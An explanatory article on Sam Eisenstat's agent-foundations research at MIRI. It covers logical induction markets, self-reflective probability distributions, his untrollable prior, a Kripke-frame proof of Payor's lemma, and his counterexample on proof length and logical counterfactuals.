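# Sam Eisenstat's research on logical uncertainty, counterfactuals and concepts

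## Who is Sam Eisenstat, and what was his part in logical induction?

Sam Eisenstat is a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. He studies the foundations of reasoning and agency: how a reasoner with limited time could hold sensible beliefs about mathematics, weigh up actions it is not going to take, and divide the world into concepts. Much of this work relates to logical induction, a 2016 theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Eisenstat did not write the paper that introduced the theory, but he discussed it with the people who did.

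### Career and position at MIRI

Eisenstat studied pure mathematics at the University of Waterloo, where he did research in mathematical logic. He then worked at Google on the automatic construction of deep learning models. MIRI hired him as a research fellow starting in early April 2017, and its announcement listed three pieces of work he had already done with the institute. "Asymptotic Decision Theory" is about how an agent should choose when it can only estimate the results of each choice. "A Limit-Computable, Self-Reflective Distribution" is about a system of probabilities that covers statements about those same probabilities. "A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals" is about whether proof length can distinguish good "what if" reasoning from bad.

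MIRI funded this kind of work as "agent foundations", mathematical research on what it is to reason, decide and hold goals, intended as groundwork for aligning AI with what people want. In January 2021 MIRI still described itself on its home page as doing "foundational mathematical research" so that smarter-than-human AI would have a positive impact. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) argued in *Logical Induction* that real AI systems will run on heuristics and approximations, and that engineers will find it easier to make those reliable if they can relate them to an ideal algorithm that behaves well in principle. They thought existing ideals were inadequate because formal logic is poorly suited to self-reference and probability theory is poorly suited to uncertainty about logic.

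MIRI announced in a 2024 newsletter that its Agent Foundations team, "including Scott Garrabrant and others", would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up and sponsored the team. As AI capabilities advanced, they grew increasingly pessimistic that this type of work would yield significant results in the time available, and they turned to other priorities. MIRI's leadership considered redirecting the team's research or keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, with restricted funding, before deciding to part ways.

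Eisenstat was nevertheless still on MIRI's staff in the spring of 2026, when its *Team* page listed him under "Staff" with the role "Research" and no longer listed Garrabrant. MIRI named only Garrabrant in the 2024 announcement, so it is unclear whether Eisenstat ever counted as part of the departing team. The biography on the institute's site, MIRI's *Sam Eisenstat*, gives logical uncertainty as his current work, but its wording matches that of a much older staff page, so it is weak evidence of what he does now.

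Bylines don't settle the matter either. In December 2024, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, gave MIRI as the affiliation of both Eisenstat, a co-author, and Garrabrant, who by then should have been gone for months. (The paper offers an alternative to causal graphs, the diagrams of arrows that represent cause and effect. Those diagrams run into trouble when one variable is an exact function of others, as the temperature of a gas is of the energies of its particles. Three of the six authors claim equal contribution, and Eisenstat is not one of the three.)

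Eisenstat has made no known public statement on MIRI's strategy. Soares and Yudkowsky were pessimistic in 2024, but Eisenstat's continued presence at the institute doesn't show whether he shares their view.

### Uncertainty about what follows

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things you already know. Garrabrant and colleagues explain it with a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, and you would have to look at the coin to find out. Or the program might work out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, in which case you already have all the information you need but haven't had time to do the calculation.

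Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow doubt about the digit. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because in logic any statement implies a mathematical truth. By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So a perfect Bayesian, someone who handles all uncertainty by those laws, must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating anything.

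I. J. Good recognised this problem as early as 1950. Several people have proposed the obvious fix of suspending the law until somebody proves the implication, but that doesn't determine what probability the claim should have in the meantime. If there is no quick way to predict distant digits of pi, then roughly 10 per cent seems right for "the nth digit is a 7", and ideally a theory would yield that number.

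### The logical induction criterion

*Logical Induction* models reasoning as a stock market. Every sentence of a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic (PA, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers), has a share worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts prices at which it must both buy and sell. A price of 75 cents means the reasoner gives the sentence a probability of 75 per cent. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process produces theorems. By day n, for example, it might have produced every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters.

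A trader is a procedure that tries to make money from the posted prices. For each day, it produces a strategy that turns the history of prices, including that day's, into orders to buy and sell. It must produce its strategy for day n in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A trader needs no mathematical knowledge. For example, if the market prices a sentence differently from its double negation, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one without interpreting either sentence.

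Beating this market needs a careful definition because many sentences are never proved or refuted. Each day, Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's holdings under every way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with what the deductive process has established so far. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit.

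If a market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader can buy one share a day. The trader risks only a finite sum before the sentence is proved, and gains 50 cents a day forever after. Profits from arbitrage also count, even when the shares never pay out. If PA proves "A or B" but can prove neither A nor B, a trader can buy ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, spending 5 dollars on holdings worth at least 10 dollars.

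A *logical inductor* is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits. The idea comes from the "Dutch book" arguments for probability theory, according to which a rational person's betting odds should never let a bookmaker guarantee himself a profit. But a bookmaker can do this merely by knowing a logical fact that the bettor doesn't, so only a logically omniscient bettor is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues require safety only against efficient bookmakers.

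They also proved that such markets exist and that a computer can run one. For any single trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. The construction lists all the traders and combines them into one "supertrader", which includes more of them each day. It then sets each day's prices based on the supertrader's strategy.

The other properties all follow from the criterion, usually by an argument that some trader could get rich if the property failed. For example, prices converge, because if the price of a sentence swung forever between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could keep buying at the bottom and selling at the top. In the limit, the prices are also coherent, meaning that they satisfy the laws of probability, with theorems at 1 and contradictions at 0.

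It is easy to give every theorem a probability of 1 in the limit. A program could start every statement at 0 and move each theorem to 1 when its proof was found, but its values would be useless until then. Logical inductors are interesting because they get things right early. For example, a very slow program might output 0, 1 or 2 on every input, even though no general proof of this exists. Each instance can be proved by running the program, but that may take an enormous amount of time. A logical inductor's price for the nth instance on day n still approaches 1 as n grows, however long the program would take to run. Similarly, if no efficient method predicts the digits of pi, its price on day n for "the nth digit of pi is a 7" approaches 0.1.

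For any computable function f, however fast-growing, the inductor eventually assigns a probability near 1 on day n to the claim that PA proves no contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer. But its probability that PA is consistent outright stays strictly between 0 and 1, because PA, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute its own consistency.

### Why traders must bet continuously

Traders also must not switch abruptly between buying and selling as prices change. This condition lets the reasoner have beliefs about its own beliefs. The diagonal trick that Gödel used can produce a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, a share pays a dollar, so traders should buy. If the price is 50 cents or more, the share pays nothing, so they should sell. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would clear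 the market.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require that a trader's orders vary continuously with prices. A trader that buys a share at 49 cents and sells one at 51 must then do neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there. In effect, the trader can respond to prices only with finite precision.

If there is one paradoxical sentence for each day, with a threshold of 50 cents, the inductor's prices for these sentences converge to 50 cents, so closely that no trader can tell whether they are above or below it. If the threshold is 80 cents, the prices converge to 80 cents. The authors suspect that continuity is a general way for limited reasoners to escape the classic paradoxes of self-reference.

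### What the authors concede

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and its running time "abysmal". Its guarantees hold in the limit or asymptotically, and there is no computable bound on how long one must wait for them. Users also can't direct the algorithm to concentrate on a particular question they care about, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

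One might also want a reasoner's belief in "every number has property F" to approach certainty as the reasoner checks more cases. Logical inductors don't do this in general, and Will Sawin and Abram Demski had already shown that no computable procedure can do it while also having the coherence and open-mindedness of logical inductors.

The limitation that matters most for Eisenstat's other work concerns counterpossible questions, which ask what would follow if something logically impossible were true. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves of a certain unexpected kind. Since the proof of 1994, strict logic has allowed only the answer that everything follows. A logical inductor probably gives reasonable answers to such a question while the proof is still far off, but the authors could not guarantee this. Such questions matter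 outside philosophy because a deterministic agent that compares three actions has to ask what would happen if its program produced each of three outputs, and at least two of those are impossible.

### Authorship, and Eisenstat's comments since

Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor wrote *Logical Induction*. MIRI called Garrabrant the primary author on an older staff page. In the acknowledgements, the five authors thank Eisenstat and twelve other people for "valuable comments and discussions". There is no evidence of a larger role. He has separately co-authored work with at least two of the five, on the self-reflective distribution with Benson-Tilsen and on *Factored space models* with Garrabrant.

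His contributions since then take some work to find because he often publishes in forum posts and in comments under other people's posts. One example is a theorem about HCH, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idealised set-up in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of the same set-up, which can consult further copies. Eisenstat posted a proof sketch that "weak HCH", where the copies exchange only short written questions and answers, can solve every problem in EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. The person asks what a given memory cell held at a given step of the computation. This question is short because even an exponentially large step number is short when written in digits, and each answer depends in a simple way on a fixed number of other answers.

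Some of Eisenstat's ideas appear in other people's writing. Abram Demski says that his post *Condensation and relevance* (2026) came out of conversations with Eisenstat about condensation, Eisenstat's theory of concepts. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* mentions an approach of Eisenstat's that is "maybe unfinished, unpublished". *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey that appears to be Eisenstat's own, says that its author has defined a central notion differently in different places and that there is no good reference for it yet.

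His comments on logical inductors are also short, technical, and mostly replies. One critic had complained that the criterion is "pointwise". Eisenstat took this to mean that the criterion considers traders one at a time. Each trader must fail to exploit the market, but this doesn't seem to guarantee that the market is ever good overall. Eisenstat accepted the description but didn't think it was a defect, calling the criterion "pretty good" and as much as anyone could actually ask for.

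His reason is that a single efficient trader can simultaneously enforce coherence on a set of sentences that grows polynomially with time, search for proofs using many different strategies, and enforce a growing number of statistical patterns. Since the market must eventually withstand that trader, it must eventually do well at all three together. This seems right, but it doesn't bound how long "eventually" is, a drawback the authors had already listed.

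Elsewhere he congratulated someone on a proof that used liar sentences, which are related to the self-pricing sentence above, and asked as a follow-up whether the set of limits of logical inductors is convex. Different inductors can converge to different final probabilities. Averaging two such limits sentence by sentence gives a coherent set of probabilities, because averages of coherent probabilities are coherent. Eisenstat wanted to know whether the average is also the limit of some logical inductor. This isn't obvious, because the criterion constrains the whole path of prices, and averaging two acceptable paths may not give a third.

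Eisenstat wrote that a logical inductor's day-to-day behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers end up doing something that feels like worst-case analysis, such as imagining a hostile trader with plenty of money. He expected the problems found this way to correspond to real problems in superintelligent agents, but said this was a difficult question.

A last comment concerns his long-standing interest in how theories of logical uncertainty compare with Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian begins with a prior, the probabilities held before seeing any evidence. Eisenstat wondered whether logic should work the same way, or whether one should begin from a better-informed point of view and try to "un-update" from it, instead of looking for a logical prior that exists "at the beginning of time". He said his reader might have heard such ideas from "Scott", presumably Garrabrant, and that he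 wasn't sure the perspective was correct.

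## How can a reasoner assign probabilities to mathematics and to its own beliefs?

### Probabilities about probabilities

By December 2015, the year before *Logical Induction* appeared, Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen had answered a question about a reasoner's knowledge of its own beliefs. Suppose a function P gives a probability to every sentence of a language that can express arithmetic. If the language can also define P, some sentences will be about P itself, such as "P gives Goldbach's conjecture a probability above 90 per cent". Ideally, P would assign accurate probabilities to those sentences too.

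A reasoner can't give probability 1 to every true statement about its own probabilities. Suppose its probability assignment P did, and let L be a sentence that is true exactly when P(L) is below 1/2, the same kind of sentence that forced traders to bet continuously. If P(L) is below 1/2, then P gives that fact probability 1. The fact is equivalent to L, so P(L) must be 1, which is a contradiction. If P(L) is 1/2 or more, the same reasoning applied to the negation of L makes P(L) equal to 0, which is also a contradiction.

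Paul Christiano had found a slightly weaker condition, the reflection schema. Whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two rational numbers a and b, P must assign probability 1 to the statement that it does. Under this schema, P(L) can be exactly 1/2. P assigns probability 1 to "P(L) is between 0.499 and 0.501", and to the same claim for any narrower interval around 1/2. But it can still assign probability 1/2 to "P(L) is below 1/2". Christiano proved that some coherent P satisfies the schema.

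His proof treats P as a new symbol in the language, about which the axioms imply nothing specific. He then asked for a concrete formula that defines a distribution satisfying the schema for that same formula. This is harder because the axioms do imply things about a formula. The existence proof takes any candidate P and considers the coherent distributions Q that describe P's values accurately. It then uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to find a P that is itself one of the Qs describing it. The theorem requires every candidate to have at least one such Q, which can fail for a formula. For example, if the axioms prove that the formula gives some sentence a value below 0.3, and a candidate gives that sentence 0.6, no coherent Q can describe the formula as having the candidate's values.

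Benson-Tilsen explains the way round this in *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, the write-up of the joint result. The formula describes a procedure with two steps:

1. Search for a proof, from the axioms, that the function does *not* behave in some particular way on some finite list of sentences. On finding one, output values that fit the behaviour the proof ruled out.
2. If no such proof exists, output a fixed point of the kind Kakutani's theorem supplies.

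Step 1 never finds anything. If the axioms ruled out some behaviour, the function would behave in exactly that way, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. It is enough to assume that the axioms are consistent, because they could also verify the search and its result, and so would contradict themselves. Consistent axioms therefore rule out no finite pattern of behaviour, every candidate has its Q, and the fixed point exists. (The trick is a cousin of the chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action it can prove it won't take.)

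Running the procedure requires a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given program ever stops. Step 1 needs it because a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends. Step 2 uses it to go through sentences about a coherent, reflective distribution one at a time, keeping each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. The kept sentences fix every probability to any desired precision. Anything computable with a halting oracle is limit-computable, which means an ordinary program can approach it through a sequence of guesses but can't determine when the guesses are good enough.

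No ordinary program can compute a coherent distribution to any desired accuracy, even without the reflection schema. If one could, you could run it on each sentence until it excluded either 0 or 1 as the probability, and so separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. No program can separate them while giving an answer for every sentence. Much of the rest of the subject depends on this fact.

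Benson-Tilsen called the method "technical and not fundamental" and argued that an agent can't use the axioms to reason about its own beliefs in any detail, because they can't rule out any finite behaviour of the distribution. One commenter was less worried, saying that an agent could simply condition on observations of its own probabilities, provided it wasn't dogmatically wrong about them. The commenter thought the important next step was to find a distribution that gives its own reflection principle a non-zero probability, which would require a weaker principle.

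Eisenstat returned to self-reference and fixed points in November 2017 with the converse Lawvere problem. The problem asks for a topological space X and a continuous map from X onto the continuous functions from X to the interval from 0 to 1. You can think of the points of X as agents and each function as a policy that gives the probability of cooperating with each possible opponent, so that every continuous policy belongs to some agent. The usual diagonal argument doesn't rule out such a map, because it needs a continuous function from the interval to itself that moves every point, and by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there isn't one. Eisenstat showed that the map can't also have a continuous inverse. He then solved an analogous problem with computability in place of continuity, using a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can consult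 the same oracle. It may answer at random when a probability equals the threshold in the question. With such an oracle, one program can enumerate every function into the interval that programs of this kind can compute.

He left the topological question open, and McCallum (2020) later showed that the answer is no when the set of functions has the exponential topology. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (2025) still uses reflective oracles, both to define a class of game-playing strategies rich enough for Bayesian players to learn about one another and to construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. These results are also limit-computable.

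### How to troll a mathematician

A reasoner with an ordinary computer can't start out coherent, but it could start with rough probabilities and improve them as it sees more proofs. A Bayesian reasoner conditions on each theorem, discarding the possibilities the theorem rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. But someone who chooses which theorems to show it can then manipulate its beliefs at will using only true statements, which Demski calls trolling.

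Suppose A and B are independent and each has probability 1/2. There are four combinations, each with probability 1/4. Learning "A implies B" eliminates the one in which A is true and B is false. A is true in one of the remaining three, so its probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and its odds from 1:1 to 1:2. Each further implication, with a new sentence in place of B, halves the odds again, so the probability of A falls to 1/5, then 1/9, and reaches 1/1025 after ten implications. Theorems of the form "C implies A" raise the probability of A from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

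The troll doesn't need evidence against A, because if B is a theorem that the reasoner hasn't yet recognised, "A implies B" is also a theorem, whatever A is. Demski's real-life example is the Banach–Tarski paradox, which uses the axiom of choice to cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning about the paradox may lower someone's belief in the axiom.

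In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski showed how general the problem is. One result, proved mainly by Scott Garrabrant, covers any computable prior that respects propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies") and gives no theorem probability zero. For any sentence A still in doubt, some theorem must have a probability of at most 1/2 given A, because otherwise the prior could be used to separate theorems from refutable sentences. The troll finds such a theorem and shows that A implies it, which at least halves the odds on A, and then repeats the process.

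Demski had been working on reasoners that update on the *provability* of a theorem instead of the theorem itself, and proved that a troll can make some of their beliefs swing forever. The follow-up *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* argues that trolling is fairly easy, because a troll without enough computing power to halve the odds each time can use smaller steps instead.

A troll can make a reasoner arbitrarily wrong about a sentence that someone later proves or refutes. This is a problem even if you don't care what the reasoner believes about sentences that nobody can ever settle. Demski was more concerned that reasoners would troll themselves by happening to look for proofs in a misleading order.

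### Eisenstat's untrollable prior

Demski's theorem left open whether conditioning on some extra information could help. Eisenstat found that it could, and Demski wrote up the result in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, largely from Eisenstat's notes.

A random process draws sentences one at a time, forever, from a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive chance of selection. It rejects any sentence that propositional logic alone shows to contradict the sentences already accepted, which a computer can check with truth tables. A sentence's prior probability is the chance that the process ever accepts it.

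Demski had already studied priors of this sort. Eisenstat treated the sequence as the order in which truths are announced, or in which proofs arrive. When S is the seventh theorem proved, the reasoner conditions on "the seventh announcement is S", not just on "S is true". Garrabrant's argument still applies to this prior if the reasoner conditions on truth alone.

Conditioning on the announcements so far leaves the same random process with a longer history. So as long as A is undecided, the next sentence drawn has a chance of at least μ(A) of being A and at least μ(not-A) of being its negation. The probability of A therefore can't fall below μ(A) or rise above 1 − μ(not-A), whatever order the proofs come in. If μ gives A and its negation 1/1000 each, A's probability stays between 0.001 and 0.999. The ten implications above would have pushed it below 0.001.

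The same property makes the prior computable to any accuracy. Each draw has at least a 1 in 500 chance of settling A, so after 5,000 draws the chance that A is still unsettled is less than 1 in 20,000. A program can work through the possible sequences up to that length and ignore longer ones.

The bounds alone don't prevent A's probability from swinging between them forever, so convergence needs another argument. If an announcement eventually decides A, A's probability goes to 0 or 1 and stays there. Now suppose that nothing ever decides A, and again let μ(A) be 1/1000. Choose a finite set F of sentences, including A, large enough that μ gives everything outside F a total weight of 1/100,000. If you keep drawing sentences, A has about a 99 per cent chance of coming up before any sentence outside F, whatever nature has announced so far.

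There are only finitely many ways to label the sentences in F true or false, and announcements can only rule labellings out, so after some point they rule out no more. From then on, new announcements can affect the probability of A only through the roughly 1 per cent of cases in which a sentence outside F comes up first, so it barely changes. Choosing a larger F makes the remaining change as small as you like, so the probability converges.

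Eisenstat gave the explicit bound on outside sentences in a comment, after initially not understanding Demski's version of the argument. The limit depends only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order. If nature announces every theorem of PA, the limit is fully coherent, even though the prior started with only propositional logic.

### How much protection does it give?

One reader objected that the prior is still trollable in a weaker sense. The weights in μ add up to 1, so at most 99 sentences can have a weight above 1/100. Every other sentence has a guaranteed floor of 1 per cent or lower, so a troll may be able to push its probability across most of the range from 0 to 1. Any given floor above zero protects only finitely many sentences. This seems especially unnatural in arithmetic, where infinite families of sentences, such as the individual cases of an induction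 argument, differ only in the number they mention.

Another reader, answering a similar complaint, pointed out that the beliefs still converge for every sentence, even one that can't be proved or refuted. This is an improvement because a troll can then cause only finitely many large swings in the probability of any one sentence. But it doesn't answer the objection about uniformity, since the swings for an obscure sentence could be large and go on for a very long time.

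The same reader conceded that the way the prior escapes trolling is "a bit cheaty". The prior doesn't allow for the possibility that somebody is choosing the announcements. After a thousand suspiciously similar implications, the reasoner still treats them as a coincidence and expects the next sentence to come from μ.

Two years later, Demski wrote in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* that "Sam's prior is dumb" because it doesn't look for hidden rules behind what it observes. If a law governs the announcements, a reasoner with this prior expects nature to announce the law eventually. Until then, even a long run of confirming cases does little to raise the probability it assigns to the next one. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns any pattern that an efficient trader could profit from.

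Demski sketched a proof of what he labelled a "Theorem(/Conjecture)", which says that a Bayesian listening to a speaker it believes to be honest can't have computable beliefs if it meets two conditions. It must give some probability to the speaker listing any set of sentences that a program could list, and it must never give a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to more than 1. Suppose the speaker lists theorems of PA. After enough of them, the listener gives more than a 50 per cent chance to the speaker listing exactly the theorems of PA. Because it believes that everything the speaker lists is true, it must then give every theorem a probability above 1/2, and so every refutable sentence a probability below 1/2. If these probabilities were computable, a program could separate the theorems from the refutable sentences by comparing their probabilities with 1/2, which no program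 can do.

This suggests that Eisenstat's prior is simple for a reason, though it doesn't directly show that a prior that learns richly must be trollable. Logical inductors, which are coherent only in the limit, avoid the problem by not being strictly Bayesian.

Appel (2018), in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, had already tried to make the "Eisenstat prior" learn some patterns. Appel's version also samples small programs that accept or reject sequences of sentences within a time limit. It discards programs that reject the actual history and uses the rest to influence what comes next. To keep the prior computable, it gives up assigning positive probability to an infinite list of sentences, a concession Appel thought unavoidable. Appel admitted to "handwaving" about the properties, and soon found a gap. A rule can work for a long time and then reject both a sentence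 and its negation, so the reasoner comes to expect that rules that have always held will eventually fail.

### Payor's lemma, two worlds deep

Eisenstat also contributed a short proof about a different kind of self-reference, in which a statement's truth depends on whether it is provable. Here □x means "x is provable" and → means "implies". Under Löb's theorem, a classic result from the 1950s, you can prove x if you can prove □x → x. Under James Payor's lemma, you can reach the same conclusion by proving □(□x → x) → x.

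Andrew Critch applied Payor's lemma in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023). Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Critch explains in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* that □x → x then means the group is trustworthy, in the sense that if it verifies that it will cooperate, it will. Suppose each member's rule is to cooperate if they verify that the group is trustworthy. From these rules alone, one can prove that if the group verifies its trustworthiness, everyone cooperates. This is the premise the lemma requires, so everyone provably cooperates. Critch's derivation takes about six lines, compared with about 18 for a version that first proves Löb's theorem.

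Eisenstat's proof, which he posted as a comment, uses a Kripke frame instead of the derivation. A Kripke frame is a collection of possible worlds, some of which can "see" others. □x is true at a world if x is true at every world it sees. Eisenstat assumes that "□(□x → x) implies x" holds at every world and supposes, for contradiction, that x is false at some world u.

1. Since x is false at u, □(□x → x) must be false there too. So u sees some world v where "□x → x" is false.
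2. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part false. So at v, □x is true and x is false.
3. But x is false at v, so step 1 applies again, and v sees a world w where x is false.
4. Since □x is true at v, x must be true at every world v sees, including w. This is a contradiction.

So x is true at every world. A standard completeness theorem then gives a proof of x in a logic whose rules hold for provability in PA. Eisenstat commented that "we somehow need to look two possible worlds deep", from u to v and from v to w.

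At least one other person has used this picture. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a tutorial from March 2026, uses frames to show that two copies of a program called FairBot cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The Payor-style argument goes two worlds deep, while the author's earlier attempt with Löb's theorem went four. The author found two levels, roughly "I imagine you imagining me", more natural. In July the author published a follow-up titled "My 'Payorian FairBot' was just the original FairBot".

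Demski pointed out in *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) that Löb's theorem makes □(□x → x) and □x equivalent when □ means provability. But Demski was interested in the case where □ means something like "I'm confident that". Löb's theorem then looks wrong, because you can be confident that your belief about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. Payor's lemma is more likely to hold in this case. In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023), Demski conjectured that some version of it holds for many approaches to self-referential probability, but called the evidence so far "very limited".

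## What did he show about reasoning from actions an agent will not take?

### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

Suppose a program can take either a 5-dollar note or a 10-dollar note. It has access to its own source code and the rules of the game, and it decides by searching for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA) of statements like "if I take this note, I get x dollars". Once it has proved a payoff for each note, it takes the one with the higher payoff.

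The program can take the 5 even though the 10 is worth more. In logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so if the program takes the 5, the statement "if I take the 10, I get nothing" is true. Suppose the first proof the program finds is that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays nothing. It would then take the 5, which would make both statements true. Roughly speaking, PA can prove that finding such a proof would make its conclusion true, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. If the search order is unlucky, the program finds this proof first and takes the 5. Researchers call such proofs spurious.

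The usual remedy is the chicken rule, which makes the program immediately take any action it proves it won't take. If PA proved that the program would leave the 10, the program would take the 10. PA could prove that too, so PA would be inconsistent. As long as PA is consistent, then, the program can't prove in advance what it will do, so it can't dismiss the 10 merely by proving that it won't take it.

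### Eisenstat's counterexample on proof length

The chicken rule blocks one sort of bad proof, but it doesn't determine in general which "what if" claims are right. At a MIRI workshop on decision theory, Scott Garrabrant conjectured a partial test, that B is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of A if the shortest proof of "if A then B" is much shorter than any proof of "if A then not B". This is plausible in the 5-and-10 game, where a short proof from the rules shows that taking the 10 yields 10, while proving that it yields anything else requires first proving that the program won't take it.

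Garrabrant deliberately left "legitimate", "much shorter" and the proof system undefined. People had to judge legitimacy by examples such as Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a reliable predictor has put money in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second box behind. "The closed box is empty" is then a legitimate consequence of "I take both boxes", whatever you actually do. Most people at the workshop assumed the conjecture was wrong, but after many failed attempts to refute it, they nicknamed it the Trolljecture.

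Eisenstat refuted it, first in a comment and then more simply in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. His agent has a safe action that pays 5, and a risky action that pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent searches PA for a proof that the risky action pays 10. It takes the risky action if it finds one and the safe action if it doesn't. (In the original comment, the agent also obeys the chicken rule and searches through every pairing of action and payoff, with the same result.)

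PA is consistent, so it seems obvious that the risky action would pay 10. Yet PA proves that it would pay 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes the risky action. From its code, it must have found a proof that the risky action pays 10.
2. PA can check that the search succeeded, so PA also proves that the agent takes the risky action.
3. From these two facts, PA proves that the agent takes the risky action and gets 10. That can happen only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
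4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So PA is inconsistent, and the risky action pays 0.

PA does not prove that the risky action pays 10. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed, and the agent would take the risky action and get 0. PA can't rule this out. The agent therefore finds no proof, takes the safe action and gets 5. For the same reason, PA can't prove that the agent will take the safe action, so the proof above isn't spurious in the way the 5-and-10 proof was.

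The conjecture compares two proofs, but this example has only one, so Eisenstat limited the agent's search to proofs of at most n symbols. The proof that the risky action yields 0 still works, and its length grows only with the logarithm of n. PA can now also prove that the risky action yields 10, because simulating the agent shows that it plays safe, and anything follows from the false assumption that it does otherwise. This second proof must be longer than n symbols, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken the risky action. The proof with the wrong conclusion is therefore far shorter than the other.

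This depends on the intuition that 0 is wrong, which Eisenstat supported by arguing that step 1 is "causally backwards". The proof search causes the action, but step 1 uses the action to infer what the search must have found. When people reason causally with a network of variables, they cut the links from a variable to its causes before asking what would follow from changing it. Eisenstat said his example shows that logic lacks a good equivalent. He added that even someone unsure what the agent would get should be surprised if a theory of counterfactuals gave 0 with *certainty*.

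### Attempts to repair or replace the conjecture

One reader, though mostly unconvinced, suggested in defence of the strange conclusion that the agent might be consistently reasoning that freely choosing the risky action would cause arithmetic to be inconsistent. Eisenstat considered the milder idea that counterfactuals depend on what the reasoner knows, since someone reasoning in PA doesn't know that PA is consistent. But then you would expect PA to leave the payoff open, whereas it proves a definite connection between the agent's action and PA's consistency, which Eisenstat found "very odd".

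Patrick LaVictoire tried to rescue the conjecture in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* by adding relevant truths to the premises. The premises that PA is consistent and that the agent takes the risky action contradict each other, so together they prove everything, but some proofs are shorter than others. A payoff of 10 follows directly from the rules, while proving a payoff of 0 requires Gödel's theorem. Comparing the lengths therefore gives 10, the intuitive answer. According to an update at the top of the post, this version fails too, because of another counterexample by Eisenstat. Eisenstat later said there was "nothing deep" about the counterexample, as it's easy to generate statements that are hard to evaluate. *Counterfactual Induction* still uses proof length as the basis for a variant of logical induction, which requires generalising the notion of a probability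 distribution.

Another approach is to order mathematical facts by logical priority, much as causes come before effects. To see what would happen if a fact were different, you keep everything prior to it and recalculate the rest. In the counterexample, the consistency of PA would presumably come before the agent's action, so changing the action couldn't affect it. In an exchange copied beneath *a new proposal for logical counterfactuals*, Eisenstat agreed that this was intuitively sensible, but said that it was hard to define in general and "hard to even have an intuition in the general case".

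He was pessimistic about the ordering, whether it was meant to be subjective or objective. If it is subjective, meaning that it depends on what the agent knows, it has trouble with a version of Newcomb's problem where the boxes are transparent, because the agent must consider alternatives to things it can already see. If it is objective, there must be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122, which he thought absurd. He suspected the answer lay somewhere between the two.

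You can always define a causal network of logical facts by putting the agent's decision first and counting everything that provably follows from it as an effect. Eisenstat pointed out that this works wherever proof-based reasoning works and fails on his counterexample. He knew of no proposal for defining such a network that did better.

### Asymptotic decision theory

An agent that can't prove what its actions lead to might use a logical inductor to estimate their payoffs. The simplest method is to take the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. But the logical induction criterion guarantees nothing about estimates conditional on statements that turn out false, and in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* Garrabrant showed how the 5-and-10 problem returns.

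Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It buys conditional contracts, which are void if their condition isn't met, and uses them to set the expected payoff of taking the 10 below that of taking the 5. The agent sees these prices and takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 are accurate and its bets about the 10 are void, so it loses nothing and can do the same next time. A reader asked whether the market could be forced to give every action some minimum probability. Eisenstat replied that this wouldn't help, because the trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the 10.

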